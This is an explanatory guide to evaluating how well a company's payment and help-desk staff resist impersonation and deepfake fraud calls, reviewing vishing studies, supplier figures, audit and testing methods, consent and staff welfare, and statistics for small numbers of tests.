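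AI systems can now hold the conversation themselves. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which an AI caller tried to get sensitive information from 240 participants. The researchers ran it in four waves, with more explicit instructions about protecting the information each time. The caller succeeded less often as the instructions became more explicit, but still got information from some people who had been clearly warned. Participants refused outright in about 26% of calls, some citing company policy.

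This is decent evidence that a specific rule can change what people do on a live call. A rule also gives an employee a way to respond to a pushy caller without saying they don't believe them. But the participants had only just read their instructions, and the experiment didn't involve lessons from phishing emails. The evidence supports teaching a rule about calls more than relying on email training.

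### The one workplace trial with live callers

*Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) describes the trial that came closest to the experiment an employer would want. Four students rang 48 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Each caller said that the researcher's computer was sending spam, mentioned having already helped three other people that morning, and asked the researcher to download and run a program from an unfamiliar website.

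The team randomly chose some research departments to receive a leaflet about scams and a card holder that read "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." Some departments got these a week before the calls and others two weeks before.

| Group | Complied |
|---|---|
| No leaflet remembered | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Leaflet one week earlier | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Leaflet two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 (55%) |

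Bullée and colleagues conclude that awareness campaigns help only in the short term. If so, the leaflet's benefit vanished in seven days, while the German office still had about half of its gain after four months. Chance seems a likelier explanation, because one person's result changes a leaflet group's rate by nine percentage points. The published p-values are 0.03 for the one-week group against the controls and 0.02 for the one-week group against the two-week group. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives about 0.06 for both. Combining the leaflet groups gives 7 of 22 (32%), which is not clearly different from the controls.

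A more serious problem is how the researchers defined the control group. After each call, they asked whether the person remembered the leaflet and counted anyone who didn't as a control. They had sent it to departments containing about two thirds of the potential participants. If the 48 people reached were typical, about 32 should have received it, but only 22 remembered it, so perhaps ten of the 26 "controls" had received it. People who remember a leaflet may be more careful in general, and people who have just fallen for a scam may prefer not to recall a warning. Both would make the leaflet look more effective than it was. Comparing the departments as originally assigned would avoid this bias, but with only nine research groups, chance could still have a large effect on the result.

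Still, 46% of a group of scientists ran a stranger's program because a polite caller asked them to, which is a useful warning. The leaflet was about scams that include phone calls, so the result isn't evidence of whether lessons about email carry over to calls.

In the same group's *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, 31 people visited 118 employees in their offices and asked them in person for their keys. Bullée and colleagues report in the telephone paper that a leaflet and a reminder significantly reduced the number who handed them over. So a warning can affect how people respond to a live request. It is still unclear how long the effect lasts and whether an email course would have done the same.

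### Why saying yes to a recording is different

Heiding and colleagues ran a far larger study, in which 4,100 US adults heard or saw AI and human versions of five kinds of scam. Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply, rising to as many as 36% for the scam involving a relative in distress. The best predictor of their answers was how persuasive the caller seemed, which fits the Arizona results, where the story mattered a great deal.

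Telling a board that 16.5% of its staff would pay would be a mistake. The figure counts "might" as compliance, and an employee who might comply could still ring back first. Nobody in the survey had to send anything, so agreeing carried no risk. These errors make people look easier to deceive than they are. Other errors make them look harder to deceive, because participants knew they were in a study, the recording couldn't respond to their doubts, and the distressed relative wasn't their own. There is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

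The survey also concerned private individuals making decisions about their own money or information. An employee is handling someone else's money, and has a boss to please and a procedure to follow. So comparisons within the study, such as between different stories or between AI and human voices, are more useful to an employer than the overall rate.

A smaller study points to less danger from calls than from emails. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), phishing emails succeeded 48.3% of the time and phone scams 6.6%, and the most common reason for refusing a call was distrust. The percentages are consistent with about 60 answers per channel, with 29 successes for email and four for calls, and the scenarios also differed. Still, the result is a fair objection to the idea that calls are always harder to resist. Many people now distrust unknown callers.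 A criminal who imitates the voice of someone they know may get around that distrust, but this study doesn't test that.

### What suppliers' figures are worth

Several companies now sell simulated scam calls, some using cloned voices of the customer's executives. They have run far more of these tests than academics have, so their figures deserve attention. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide for researchers, says a workplace training experiment should assign people at random, name its main outcome in advance, and report how many people dropped out and why. None of the published supplier figures below comes with a randomised untrained group.

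The most quoted figure is that phone attacks are 40% more effective than email. It comes from Verizon's annual report on data breaches (Verizon, 2026), which covers voice and text simulations as well as email ones. *2026 Verizon DBIR* (Ucar, 2026) gives the underlying median click rates, which are about 2% for phone-based simulations and 1.4% for email. The gap is 0.6 percentage points, and the phone figure is based on 35 campaigns. That figure combines calls with text messages, so it doesn't show how people respond to a voice. Click rates on San Diego's emails varied by far more than 0.6 points, so a slightly different choice of stories could produce a gap this size or reverse it.

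Ucar runs Keepnet, a supplier that contributed some of the data, and takes the gap to mean that the median employee is 40% more likely to fall for a call, "all else equal", but the comparison doesn't control for other differences. KnowBe4's *The Workforce Has a Blind Spot, and It’s Ringing* (2026) goes further and applies the 40% figure to real attacks.

Another Keepnet figure changed meaning as it was repeated. Keepnet's *2024 Voice Phishing (Vishing) Response Report* (2024) found that 6.5% of 3,279 employees shared sensitive information on simulated calls. A Keepnet press release based on the same data had the headline that 70% of organisations share sensitive data. The two figures can both be true, because if a company tests 18 people and each has a 6.5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 70%. Living Security, a different supplier, then makes a different claim, that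 about 70% of companies "have been targeted" by fraudulent calls. It also calls 6.5% a baseline for employees in general, but the companies in the data chose to buy call simulations, and Keepnet's customers may differ from other suppliers' customers.

Suppliers also use email phishing results to support products that simulate live impersonation. KnowBe4 describes phone scams as testing "a different muscle entirely", then supports its call product with a fall in email failures from 33.1% to 4.1% within a year for the average customer. This before-and-after comparison doesn't measure how employees respond to calls. Briscoe's *Vishing Attacks Training* describes Hoxhunt's simulations, in which an AI agent rings employees and tries to get something confidential, such as the office wifi password. Employees fail if they reveal it, but not for simply answering the phone, which is a sensible measure.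 In Hoxhunt's video exercise, though, a fake colleague asks the employee to click a link in the chat, so the test measures clicks, as email tests do. The customer success that Briscoe cites is also a fall in phishing failures, with a click rate below 2%.

Adaptive Security's *Deepfake Simulation Exercises* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that only realistic rehearsal prepares people for a cloned executive. It cites a review of 69 training studies in which training improved knowledge and attitudes but hardly changed behaviour. The review is a good reason to doubt training courses, but it doesn't show that simulated calls work better, and the company offers no controlled trial that does. The idea is plausible, since people usually get better at what they practise. A supplier with many customers could test it by delaying the exercises for a randomly chosen half of those customers' teams.

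The failure rate varies widely depending on who calls whom. In IBM's *Scam (increasingly) likely*, the tester Carruthers says she has phoned clients' help desks, posed as an employee and asked for a password reset, and that it has worked every time. She is a professional, and the staff she calls are there to help. According to Ucar, Verizon's report warns that teaching them to refuse a manipulative caller is harder than teaching people to check whether an email is external.

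| Source | Who received the request | What counts as failing | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | 3,000 university work phones | Entering digits, unless unconvinced | 3.7% |
| Keepnet | 3,279 customers' employees | Sharing sensitive information | 6.5% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 4,100 US adults | Saying they would or might comply | 16.5% |
| Aburrous and colleagues | 50 employees, from colleagues | Giving banking credentials | 32% |
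| Bullée and colleagues | 26 people who recalled no leaflet | Running a program | 46% |
| IBM | Clients' help desks | Resetting a password | Every time |

None of these results is a baseline for the pump company, because its finance staff could perform anywhere in the table's range when faced with someone impersonating the chief executive.

### What carries over to live calls

The lessons about measurement all apply to calls, because they depend on arithmetic rather than on anything specific to email. Call tests also need an untrained group for comparison, and Arizona's thirtyfold range shows that results from different stories are as hard to compare for calls as for emails.

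The habit of pausing may carry over from email to calls, and so may practice in reporting if staff have a quick way to report a call. Training effects on calls probably fade as they do for email, but the Dutch trial is too small to show how fast. Ordinary phishing training has a small average benefit, and the benefit of live practice may differ. It could be larger because live practice resembles a real attack, or smaller because a familiar voice is harder to refuse than an email. I would want to test all of these assumptions before spending much money based on them.

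Click rates from phishing tests don't measure how many employees would pay a live impersonator. Skill at checking links and sender addresses doesn't help an employee on a phone call. A list of repeat clickers doesn't identify the people a fake executive would fool, since someone who has never clicked a phishing link may still obey a voice that sounds like their boss's.

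## Testing an organisation's response to impersonation, step by step

The pump company needs to find out whether its staff carry out its checks when somebody they trust asks for money or access. Its payment records already contain part of the answer, and it can review them without deceiving anybody.

### Write down the rule under test

Without a written rule, nobody can decide afterwards who passed. The pump company currently tells staff to "call back before paying a new account", and someone who joined a video call at the requester's invitation could claim to have done that. A testable version might read:

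1. Before adding a payee or changing a payee's bank details, a member of the payments team rings whoever made the request, on a number that was on file before the request arrived.
2. The team member records the number, the time and who answered.
3. A second person, who did not take the request, looks at that record and the invoice before approving the payment.
4. If nobody answers, the payment waits. No executive can waive this rule.

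The third point would have helped Joan's colleague, who approved the payment based on her note. The fourth is there because staff often improvise when a supplier in another time zone doesn't pick up. The company should tell staff about the rule well before testing it, or the test will mostly measure who has read the rule.

The rule doesn't need to mention deepfakes. Adaptive Security cites a survey in which 61% of executives said their companies had no protocol for deepfakes, but some of those companies may have a call-back rule that would work well against them.

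### The evidence for each check

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a trial in which randomly chosen payments teams had to call back and others didn't. The case for call-backs rests on reasoning and on individual fraud cases in which a check worked or was missing, and neither shows how often employees make the call.

The evidence for second approval has the same gap. The value of a second approval depends on whether the approver looks at anything the first employee didn't supply. A company can get some idea of this from its own system. If approvers release most payments within ten seconds of opening them, they aren't reading the invoices. The company can also plant faulty requests in a test copy of the system, such as a payment with no call record, and count how many the approvers catch.

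There is even less evidence that code words work. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers cloned volunteers' voices and used them to call a relative or friend from a number that person trusted. The 14 participants found the calls highly persuasive and saw code words as the only immediate defence, but the study did not test whether code words work. A code word might suit a treasury team of five. In a larger group someone will forget it or write it down, and an employee who says it to a false executive has given it away.

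A delay gives people time to discover a fraud. Since 30 October 2024, UK law has let banks hold outgoing payments for longer when they suspect fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the UK's payments regulator, found no comparable data on how many payments banks hold or how many of those are genuine. One payment provider worried that stopping business payments could leave staff unpaid.

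The same evaluation found that the value of push payment scams over the UK's instant payment system was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023. Frontier Economics attributes at least part of this fall to a rule that makes banks reimburse victims. Banks tightened several controls over the same period, so we can't tell from the fall whether delays helped. The reimbursement rule covers only individuals, businesses with fewer than ten employees and small charities, so a British company the size of Joan's would not be reimbursed under it.

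A company can impose its own delay on first payments to new accounts. A 24-hour hold on Joan's payment would have ended the day before she mentioned the payment to the real chief executive, so it would have helped only if somebody had used that time to check.

#### Payee-name matching

Banks in the UK and the EU now compare the name a payer enters with the name on the receiving account. The British service, Confirmation of Payee, carries out more than two million checks a day and covers over 99% of payments on the instant system, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. The regulator considers the service successful at preventing fraud but does not estimate how much it has prevented.

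The EU version is called Verification of Payee. Eurozone banks had to have it ready by 9 October 2025, according to Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee*. By April 2026, 2,768 payment providers had joined the scheme, according to the European Payments Council's *EPC update on payment schemes and VOP deployment* (2026). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, counted 57.4 million verifications in the first five months of its own service and found in a survey that the public considered it useful. These figures show that people use the checks, but not whether the checks reduce fraud.

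The one dramatic figure, an 81% cut in "all-cause fraud", is hard to believe. RegTech Analyst's *Verification of Payee*, an article based on the views of the software company Tietoevry Banking, attributes the cut to name checks in the Netherlands but cites no study. Checking payees' names can't prevent a criminal from using a stolen card, for example.

Warnings are also common, which makes each one less informative. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports that in December and January 66% of checks gave a match, 13% a near match, 19% no match and 2% no answer. If one payment in 10,000 were fraudulent, and every fraudulent payment produced "no match", a clerk would see about 1,900 such warnings for each fraud. The clerk needs to know how to respond to a warning, and the obvious response is to ring the payee on the old number.

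Name matching should work best against invoice fraud, where the clerk enters a real supplier's name with a criminal's account number. It is weaker against a fraudster posing as a lawyer, who can supply both the account holder's name and the number, and explain why they aren't what the employee expected. Joan's payment was in dollars, so neither scheme would have covered it.

Companies can also lose the protection without noticing. Businesses may opt out of name checks on payments they submit in bulk, which is how many of them pay suppliers. Convera's *Verification of Payee (VoP)* explains that a single euro payment still gets a check. An executive at the payments company EBA Clearing told Treasury Today that many companies are waiting to opt in because their systems can't yet process the results. An audit should therefore find out which payments get a name check.

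### Choose a method

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of payment records | Whether staff follow the rule in ordinary work | Few or no requests came from a skilled impostor |
| Discussion exercise | Gaps in the rule and confusion about who decides | People describe what they would do |
| Announced drill | Whether staff are able to carry out the checks | They know it is a drill |
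| Unannounced call | What staff do when they believe the request | Distress, cost and few results |

In a discussion exercise, managers talk through an imagined fraud for an hour or two. This doesn't measure behaviour, but they may discover problems, for example that nobody can reach the bank's fraud desk after six o'clock. An announced drill gives a rough upper limit on how well staff would respond to a real attempt. If they can't find the right phone number when they know they are practising, they are unlikely to find it under pressure.

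U.S. Bank advises businesses to simulate suspicious phone calls so that employees can practise, but offers no evidence that this helps. It makes sense to do the audit and fix any problems it finds before simulating a call. If the records already show that managers waive the rule, deceiving Joan's successor would cause distress and reveal little new.

### Audit the payment records

In this invented example, the pump company changed suppliers' bank details 400 times last year. The payment system has a record of a call-back for 372 of them, or 93%. The auditor checks the other 28 changes against the phone log and emails, then asks the clerks what happened.

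| What the auditor finds | Changes |
|---|---|
| Clerk rang the right number but did not record it | 9 |
| Clerk rang the number given in the request | 5 |
| Clerk checked by email only | 4 |
| Manager told the clerk to skip the call | 7 |
| No explanation | 3 |

Nine of the 28 cases are only bad record-keeping. The seven waivers are the most serious, because the clerks have learned from them that a senior person can waive the rule, and someone impersonating the chief executive would ask for that. All seven came in the last week of a quarter. They make up less than 2% of the changes but 22% of the money later paid to changed accounts. Five came from the finance director, so giving the clerks another course would not address the problem.

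None of the 28 changes was fraudulent, which shows only that no criminal made use of those gaps last year.

The auditor also has to check the 372 cases marked "call-back done", because that mark is only the clerk's own account. The auditor draws 60 of them at random and looks them up in the phone log. In 48 cases, the clerk rang a number that had been on file for some time. In seven, the clerk rang the number given in the request. In three, the clerk rang the number on file, but someone had changed it the week before after receiving an email. The log shows no call for the other two.

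Clerks followed the rule in only 80% of the sampled records. If that rate holds for all 372 records, clerks made about 298 proper call-backs, and adding the nine unrecorded ones gives 307 out of 400, or 77%. With only 60 records checked, the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower, but it is probably well below 93%. By the same calculation, clerks rang an unsafe number in about 62 of the recorded cases, probably thinking they had complied. That is more than twice the number of changes with no record.

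An audit of completed changes misses the frauds that clerks caught, because a clerk who discovers a fraud and cancels the request leaves no change to count. The company should therefore also keep a list of refused and abandoned requests. It should repeat the exercise for new payees, since Joan's fraud involved a new account rather than a change to an existing one.

### Choose whom to test

If the audit leaves an important question open, the company can move on to calls. It should test the people a criminal would ring.

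| Role | Request to simulate | Unsafe action | Check under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Payment to a new account | Releasing the money | Call-back and second approval |
| Help desk | Lost access to an account | Resetting the password for a stranger | Call to the employee's registered number |
| Personnel | Change to the account for someone's salary | Changing it without a check | Call to the employee |
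| Executives | Order for an unusual payment | Telling staff to skip the rule | Call to the supposed requester |

Companies can make the mistake of testing whoever is convenient. In their telephone trial, Bullée and colleagues left out professors, secretaries and support staff to limit disruption, which was reasonable at a university. A company that did the same would leave out executives and their assistants, who can cause some of the largest losses. A help desk also needs its own measure, because its staff routinely handle requests from strangers and may never process a payment.

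### Get legal approval and consent

The company's lawyers should approve the plan before anyone makes a recording. The relevant law varies by country and may cover employment, personal data, recorded calls and false caller numbers. Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm (2020) examined simulated phishing in terms of security, data protection and trust at work. According to a summary by KIT (2020), the German university where two of them work, it is often unclear what is legally, technically and ethically acceptable. The limits are unlikely to be clearer for a live call in a real person's voice. The company should also avoid posing as a real law firm, bank or police force, which have not agreed to take part.

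The person whose voice the company imitates must consent in writing and must be able to refuse. Refusing is easier for a chief executive than for a junior manager whose boss is asking. Doppel, a security company, points out that in the EU this imbalance of power casts doubt on whether an employee's consent is freely given. It also reports that Californian law requires contracts for the use of someone's voice to include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. Lawyers should check both points, as Doppel is not a legal authority.

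A consent form could name the dates of the test, the people who may use the voice and the date they will delete it. It should also forbid the supplier from using the recordings for anything else. In *Deepfake*, a description of its service, the supplier Whalemate promises that the clip will be "destroyed or archived" under the client's legal rules. Deletion is safer because, as Doppel warns, a dishonest insider could use stored voice clones to impersonate people. The company should keep a written list of every clip it made so that it can identify any that leak.

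#### Telling the staff

Deciding what to tell the people who will receive the calls is harder. Sasse, quoted by the Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security, calls it "simply unfair" to start a phishing campaign without informing employees first. Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, asked 793 people to imagine reviewing a plan for a campaign. The participants found the plan more acceptable if employees had consented beforehand. They were judging a plan on paper, so someone who has just been fooled may feel differently.

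Researchers have handled consent in opposite ways. In their six-week trial, Lain and colleagues obtained a waiver of consent, explained everything in an email at the end and gave people 60 days to withdraw their data. In *ImmuniFraug* (2026), a fraud simulation for students, every participant signed a form that described the simulation and the discomfort it might cause.

A fair compromise is for the company to tell the finance team months ahead that test calls will come at some point in the year, and to let anyone opt out privately. The warning needn't ruin the test. Harris and colleagues warned 186 people at a university to expect a scam call within three months, and many still fell for it. The company should report how many people opted out, because those who remain may be more confident than those who left.

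### Score what people do

The company should record how far each request got, because a single pass or fail leaves out most of what a call can reveal. The table adds invented results for 20 calls to finance staff, and each row counts only calls that reached the row above.

| Stage | Calls out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Employee engages with the caller's request | 17 |
| Employee consults nobody | 12 |
| Employee prepares the payment | 8 |
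| Employee makes no proper call-back | 5 |
| Second approver approves | 4 |
| Someone releases the payment | 3 |

Engaging with the caller is not a failure, because finance staff have to listen to executives. In this example, consultation stopped five requests, the call-back stopped three and the second approver stopped one. If the company had scored only the eight prepared payments, it would have concluded that 40% of attempts succeed, instead of the actual 15%.

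Doubts that employees voice should not affect the score. Bhatti and colleagues mention earlier phone-scam research in which people often complied despite saying they were suspicious.

The company should record how long staff take to raise the alarm. It should also record whether staff who refused the request reported it, because a criminal might ring a colleague next.

The company has to set the scoring rules before the first call. Otherwise a manager may later give an employee credit for calling back when the employee rang the number in the email. The company should also decide in advance how hard the callers will push. Ending each call at the first clear refusal keeps the calls comparable and spares staff further pressure, but it makes staff look slightly more resistant than they are, since a criminal would probably try again.

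### Assign teams at random

Suppose a larger company has 24 regional finance teams. It randomly picks 12 whole teams to receive calls in a clone of the finance director's voice. The other 12 get the same request from an ordinary caller.

The meaning of the comparison depends on who the ordinary caller claims to be. If this caller also claims to be the finance director, in a voice that isn't the director's, the difference in results shows how much the familiar voice matters. If the caller claims to be the director's assistant, the test compares a criminal who has a voice clone with one who doesn't, which may be more useful for deciding where to spend money. But then the calls differ in claimed rank as well as voice, and the results can't separate the effects of the two.

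Everything else about the calls should match. Tu and colleagues varied the features of their automated calls separately and found that a false caller number was extremely effective, so both groups must see the same number. Heiding and colleagues found that delivery also matters, so the same people should make both kinds of call. If a charming caller phoned one group and a nervous caller phoned the other, the results could differ for reasons unrelated to cloning.

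The company can use the same calls to test whether training helps. When Bullée and colleagues had visitors ask employees for their office keys, half of the visitors used authority to persuade them, and a random half of the employees had received a warning beforehand. In the same way, the company could train half the teams in each voice group and delay the course for the rest. That gives four groups of six teams, and every team contributes to both the voice comparison and the training comparison.

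Employees can spoil a test by telling colleagues about it. In their telephone trial, Bullée and colleagues made all their calls on a single Monday, asked each person not to tell colleagues, and found nobody who had heard about the experiment beforehand. If a caller recognised a target's name, a different caller phoned that person. A company should copy these precautions, but keep each team in its original group for the analysis.

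The pump company has one payments desk, so it can't run this comparison. With three or four teams it could, but chance might easily produce a large difference in results. Small companies would do better to join a trial across many firms, perhaps through their bank or trade body, and rely on audits in the meantime.

### Include genuine requests

A team can stop every fake request by refusing anything unusual. *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* found a general distrust of calls. This distrust protects the company's money but may also delay a real acquisition.

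The company should mix the fake requests with genuine but unusual ones, such as a real executive ringing from a new phone to ask for an early payment to a supplier. Suppose two teams each receive ten fake requests and ten genuine ones.

| Team | Fake requests stopped | Genuine requests completed the same day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Team B is slightly better if we count only the fake requests. But its managers will soon tire of waiting for genuine payments and start granting exceptions, and the company may end up with the waivers that the auditor found.

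Holding a genuine request until the call-back succeeds is correct and shouldn't count as a refusal. It becomes a wrongful refusal if the executive has confirmed the request on the known number and the employee still won't act. The company should also record the delay, because busy employees are more likely to keep doing a check that takes ten minutes than one that takes a day. Whoever scores the results should work from the records without knowing which requests were fake.

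### Make sure no money can move

Adaptive Security recommends using fictional payment data and isolated systems. However, an invented account number may belong to somebody, so the receiving account should be one that the company owns. The company then keeps the money if every other precaution fails. The treasury team should also block payments to this account in advance.

If the company isolates the test in a special system that employees have to log in to, they will know that it is a test. The company can instead let them prepare and approve the request in the normal system and have a treasury manager who knows about the test intercept it before release. The last row of the scoring table then describes a decision to release the payment, not an actual payment.

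To test the help desk and personnel teams, the company can create a fictitious employee whose account gives access to nothing and whose salary is zero. Callers should interrupt anyone who starts to read out a real password, because the company doesn't need it. Lain and colleagues likewise avoided recording the passwords that people entered in both of their phishing trials.

Even if no money moves, an alarmed employee might freeze genuine payments or ring the police. Somebody who knows about the test should be ready to answer within minutes, and the real executive should be reachable throughout. Adaptive Security also recommends publishing the conditions under which the test will stop. *ImmuniFraug* gave its participants a keyword that ended the simulation at once, which would work for an announced drill. In an unannounced drill, the caller has to end the call if the employee seems distressed.

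### Limit the harm to staff

During the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, the company cancelled a simulated chief-executive fraud. The paper says it "caused unwanted confusion inside the company" but doesn't explain what the confusion was. Employees may have asked each other or the real chief executive whether the message was genuine. That is what they ought to do, but a company that hasn't prepared for those questions can lose control of the test. It would be sensible to try the test on one team first.

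*Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) measured how stressed employees felt straight after a simulated phishing email at a manufacturer with over 16,000 staff. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who clicked rated their stress at 5.40 on average, and people who reported the email rated theirs at 3.39.

The gap doesn't mean that failing the test raised stress by two points. The people who clicked rated their stress on an average working day at 5.50, slightly higher than their level after the test. Those who reported the email rated theirs at 4.81, so their stress after the test was well below its usual level, perhaps because they had just seen a message congratulating them. But when asked directly, the clickers said they felt a little more stressed than before. They were also less confident about recognising phishing than the people who reported the email, though that may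 have been true before the test.

Most respondents in that study thought the campaign was effective, including 82% of the clickers who answered an open question about it. But one respondent wrote that they now felt "worthless within the company". Only 5% of those who clicked or reported filled in the questionnaire, so it is hard to say how common such reactions are. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of a simulated call in the boss's voice, which could well be more upsetting than an email from a stranger.

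The false story used in the test also matters. Schwab and colleagues describe how Tribune Publishing, an American newspaper company, sent staff a phishing test that promised bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000 after years of layoffs and pay cuts. The public backlash damaged the company's reputation. A test can just as well use an urgent supplier payment, without mentioning pay, redundancy or a sick relative.

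### Debrief without punishment, then test again

Someone other than the employee's manager should debrief the employee on the same day. The debriefer explains that the call was a test, that no money moved and that nothing will go on the employee's record, then asks what made the check difficult. If three people say they couldn't find the finance director's number, the company needs a better directory.

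Schwab and colleagues found that people considered a campaign less acceptable if employees who clicked faced dismissal, or even an interview. A debriefing should therefore not look like a disciplinary meeting. The paper also cites a warning from Volkamer and colleagues that employees who fear consequences may avoid reporting incidents, so a company that punishes an employee for paying may learn of the next fraud late.

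Managers should see results for teams, not named people, and should not see a team's result if the team is so small that the result identifies someone. The company in the 15-month trial assured the researchers that it would not use the data to assess employees' performance. A written promise of this kind before the test is better than a reassurance afterwards.

The company should repair the rule and the directory before it tests again. The next test needs a new story, because staff who have heard about a false acquisition will recognise another one without having learned to call back. CREST similarly advises against using the same awareness message repeatedly. But a new story may be easier or harder to detect, so if there are enough teams, half of them should get the two stories in the opposite order, as with phishing emails.

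A retest after about a month shows whether the fixes worked, and another after six months shows whether staff still make the verification calls. Between retests, the company can audit its payment records every quarter, starting with those from the quarter's last week, when the finance director used to grant the waivers.

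## Calculating what a small number of tests can show

Only four people at the pump company can release a large payment, so even a year of careful testing will produce few results. Suppose that it makes 20 test calls and nobody fails. The obvious failure rate to report is zero, but staff who failed 3.4% of the time would have an even chance of the same perfect record. (The test results, failure rates and sums of money below are invented illustrations, except where they come from a named study.)

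### What no failures can show

Suppose every test has the same chance p of ending in failure, and that no result affects another. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 tests, this gives 13.9%. If the true failure rate were 14%, the company would pass all 20 tests about one time in 20, and less often if the rate were higher.

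The rule of three gives an approximate upper bound without a calculator. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting a series of operations in which a serious complication had not occurred. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a damaged blood vessel. The upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

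The rule gives too high an upper limit when the number of tests is very small. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Browne suggests 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which is nearly exact for more than three tests.

| Tests, none failed | Exact upper bound | 3/n | 3/(n + 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60.0% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% | 13.8% |
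| 60 | 4.9% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Two bounds are directly comparable only if they use the same confidence level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that the exact formula works for other levels. Replacing 0.05 with 0.2 lowers the bound for 20 tests to 8%, but staff with an 8% failure rate would have about a one-in-five chance of passing all 20.

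If x of the n tests fail, the upper bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, which most spreadsheets can calculate. For 20 tests, the bound is 14% with no failures, 22% with one and 28% with two. *Metaprop*, a guide to a statistics program, gives the matching formula for a range with both a lower and an upper end. If three of 20 calls end in a released payment, the observed failure rate is 15%, but the result is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 38%.

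Neither zero nor the upper bound is a good single estimate of the failure rate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n), which gives 2% for 20 clean tests. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, prefer to start from a distribution that describes what people believed before the tests, then update it with the results. If every failure rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimate after 20 clean tests is 4.5%. But that starting point implies a 50% chance that most fraud attempts would succeed, which few companies believe about themselves. If the company's earlier knowledge was equivalent to about one failure in ten tests, the estimate is one in 30, or 3.3%. The starting belief strongly affects the estimate when there is so little data, so the company should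 write it down before testing.

### Colleagues tend to fail together

The formulas so far assume that results are independent, but people in one team share a manager, a phone directory and a sense of what counts as urgent. If their manager waives call-backs at the end of each quarter, they will probably all fail the same test. Team members also warn each other, which is partly why Tóth and colleagues spread staff over 30 groups in their phishing study.

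The within-team correlation measures how alike teammates' results are. At 0, one person's result gives no information about a colleague's. At 1, everyone in a team gets the same result, so there is no advantage in measuring more than one of them, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains. If 10% of all staff fail and the correlation is 0.2, someone whose teammate has failed has a 28% chance of failing too.

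To allow for this, the analyst divides the number of tests by the design effect. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the formula, where m is the number of people tested per team:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

For 60 tests in 12 teams of five, a correlation of 0.2 within teams gives a design effect of 1.8. The 60 tests are therefore equivalent to about 33 independent tests. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 5% to about 9%.

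| Within-team correlation | 60 tests count as | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.04 | 52 | 5.6% |
| 0.2 | 33 | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 13.9% |
| 1 | 12 | 22.1% |

Putting the reduced number into the exact formula is a standard survey method, which CDC's *Statistical reliability of estimates* describes as generally conservative. It is a little conservative here, since a fuller model, in which each team has its own failure rate, gives a bound of about 7% for a correlation of 0.2.

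Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for impersonation calls. Sommestad (2015), in *Social Groupings and Information Security Obedience Within Organizations*, found that an employee's department explained 15% of the variation in intention to follow security rules and a shared lunch room explained 18%, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.15 and 0.18. But Sommestad (2018), in *Work-related groups and information security policy compliance*, studied 2,291 employees and described the influence of such groups as "weak to modest". Both studies measured intentions rather than behaviour.

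*Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) reports a phishing trial at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, in which 184 work units with 10,929 employees were randomly assigned to four groups. About a third of the control group clicked on the final test email, and 22% entered a password. The click rate was seven percentage points lower among staff who had received three information emails, and nine points lower among those who had received an earlier phishing test and an explanation. These benefits are much larger than those found in the other big workplace trials, although the final test came only 12 days after the last information email and 40 days after the earlier phishing test.

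The margin of error in the ministry trial was nearly twice what it would have been if all employees had behaved independently. About 2,700 people therefore provided as much information as roughly 750 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.04. Members of a payments team might behave more alike than that, because they carry out the same procedure together, so 0.2 is a cautious assumption. The trial also shows how easily one event can affect many results. Somebody posted a notice in one division saying that the first email was fake, and nearly 3,000 employees, including some in the control group, could read it.

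A company with no failures can't estimate the correlation from its own tests, because its results don't vary. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017), which covers official US health statistics, handles this by using the full sample size and sending the figure to a reviewer. For a company with few teams, using the full sample size would give a falsely low bound, so it is better to show the bound for two or three plausible correlations. The same standards normally suppress any percentage based on fewer than 30 people, so a result from 20 calls would not normally be published.

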